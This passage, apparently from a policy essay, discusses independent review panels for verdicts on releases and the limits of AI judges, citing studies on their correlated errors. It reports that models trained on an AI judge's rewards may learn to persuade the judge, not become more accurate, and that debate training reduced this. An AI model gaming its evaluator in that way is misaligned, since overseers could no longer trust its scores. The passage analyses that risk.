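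A second panel can review verdicts without waiting for someone to appeal. If it rehears a random 5% of cases, and a group of judges has given 40 false verdicts, there is an 87% chance that it will rehear at least one of them. But a single false verdict on a major release would have only a 5% chance of review, so the panel should always review verdicts on major releases. Its members should come from a different pool than the first judges, not know the first verdict, and receive the same pay whether or not they agree with it.

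Replacing human judges with AI ones would remove the conflict created by personal shareholdings, but the developer that trains the judge would still have an interest in the verdict. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a different kind of AI judge had made with confidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% on one test. A model trained against AI judges may also learn to persuade them instead of becoming more accurate, as Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this happened when a single model was trained on an AI judge's rewards for mathematics,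 and that training with debate reduced it. AI judges may therefore be useful alongside debate, especially where human time is short. But someone without an interest in the result should choose them and test them on cases where the truth would hurt the company that made them.
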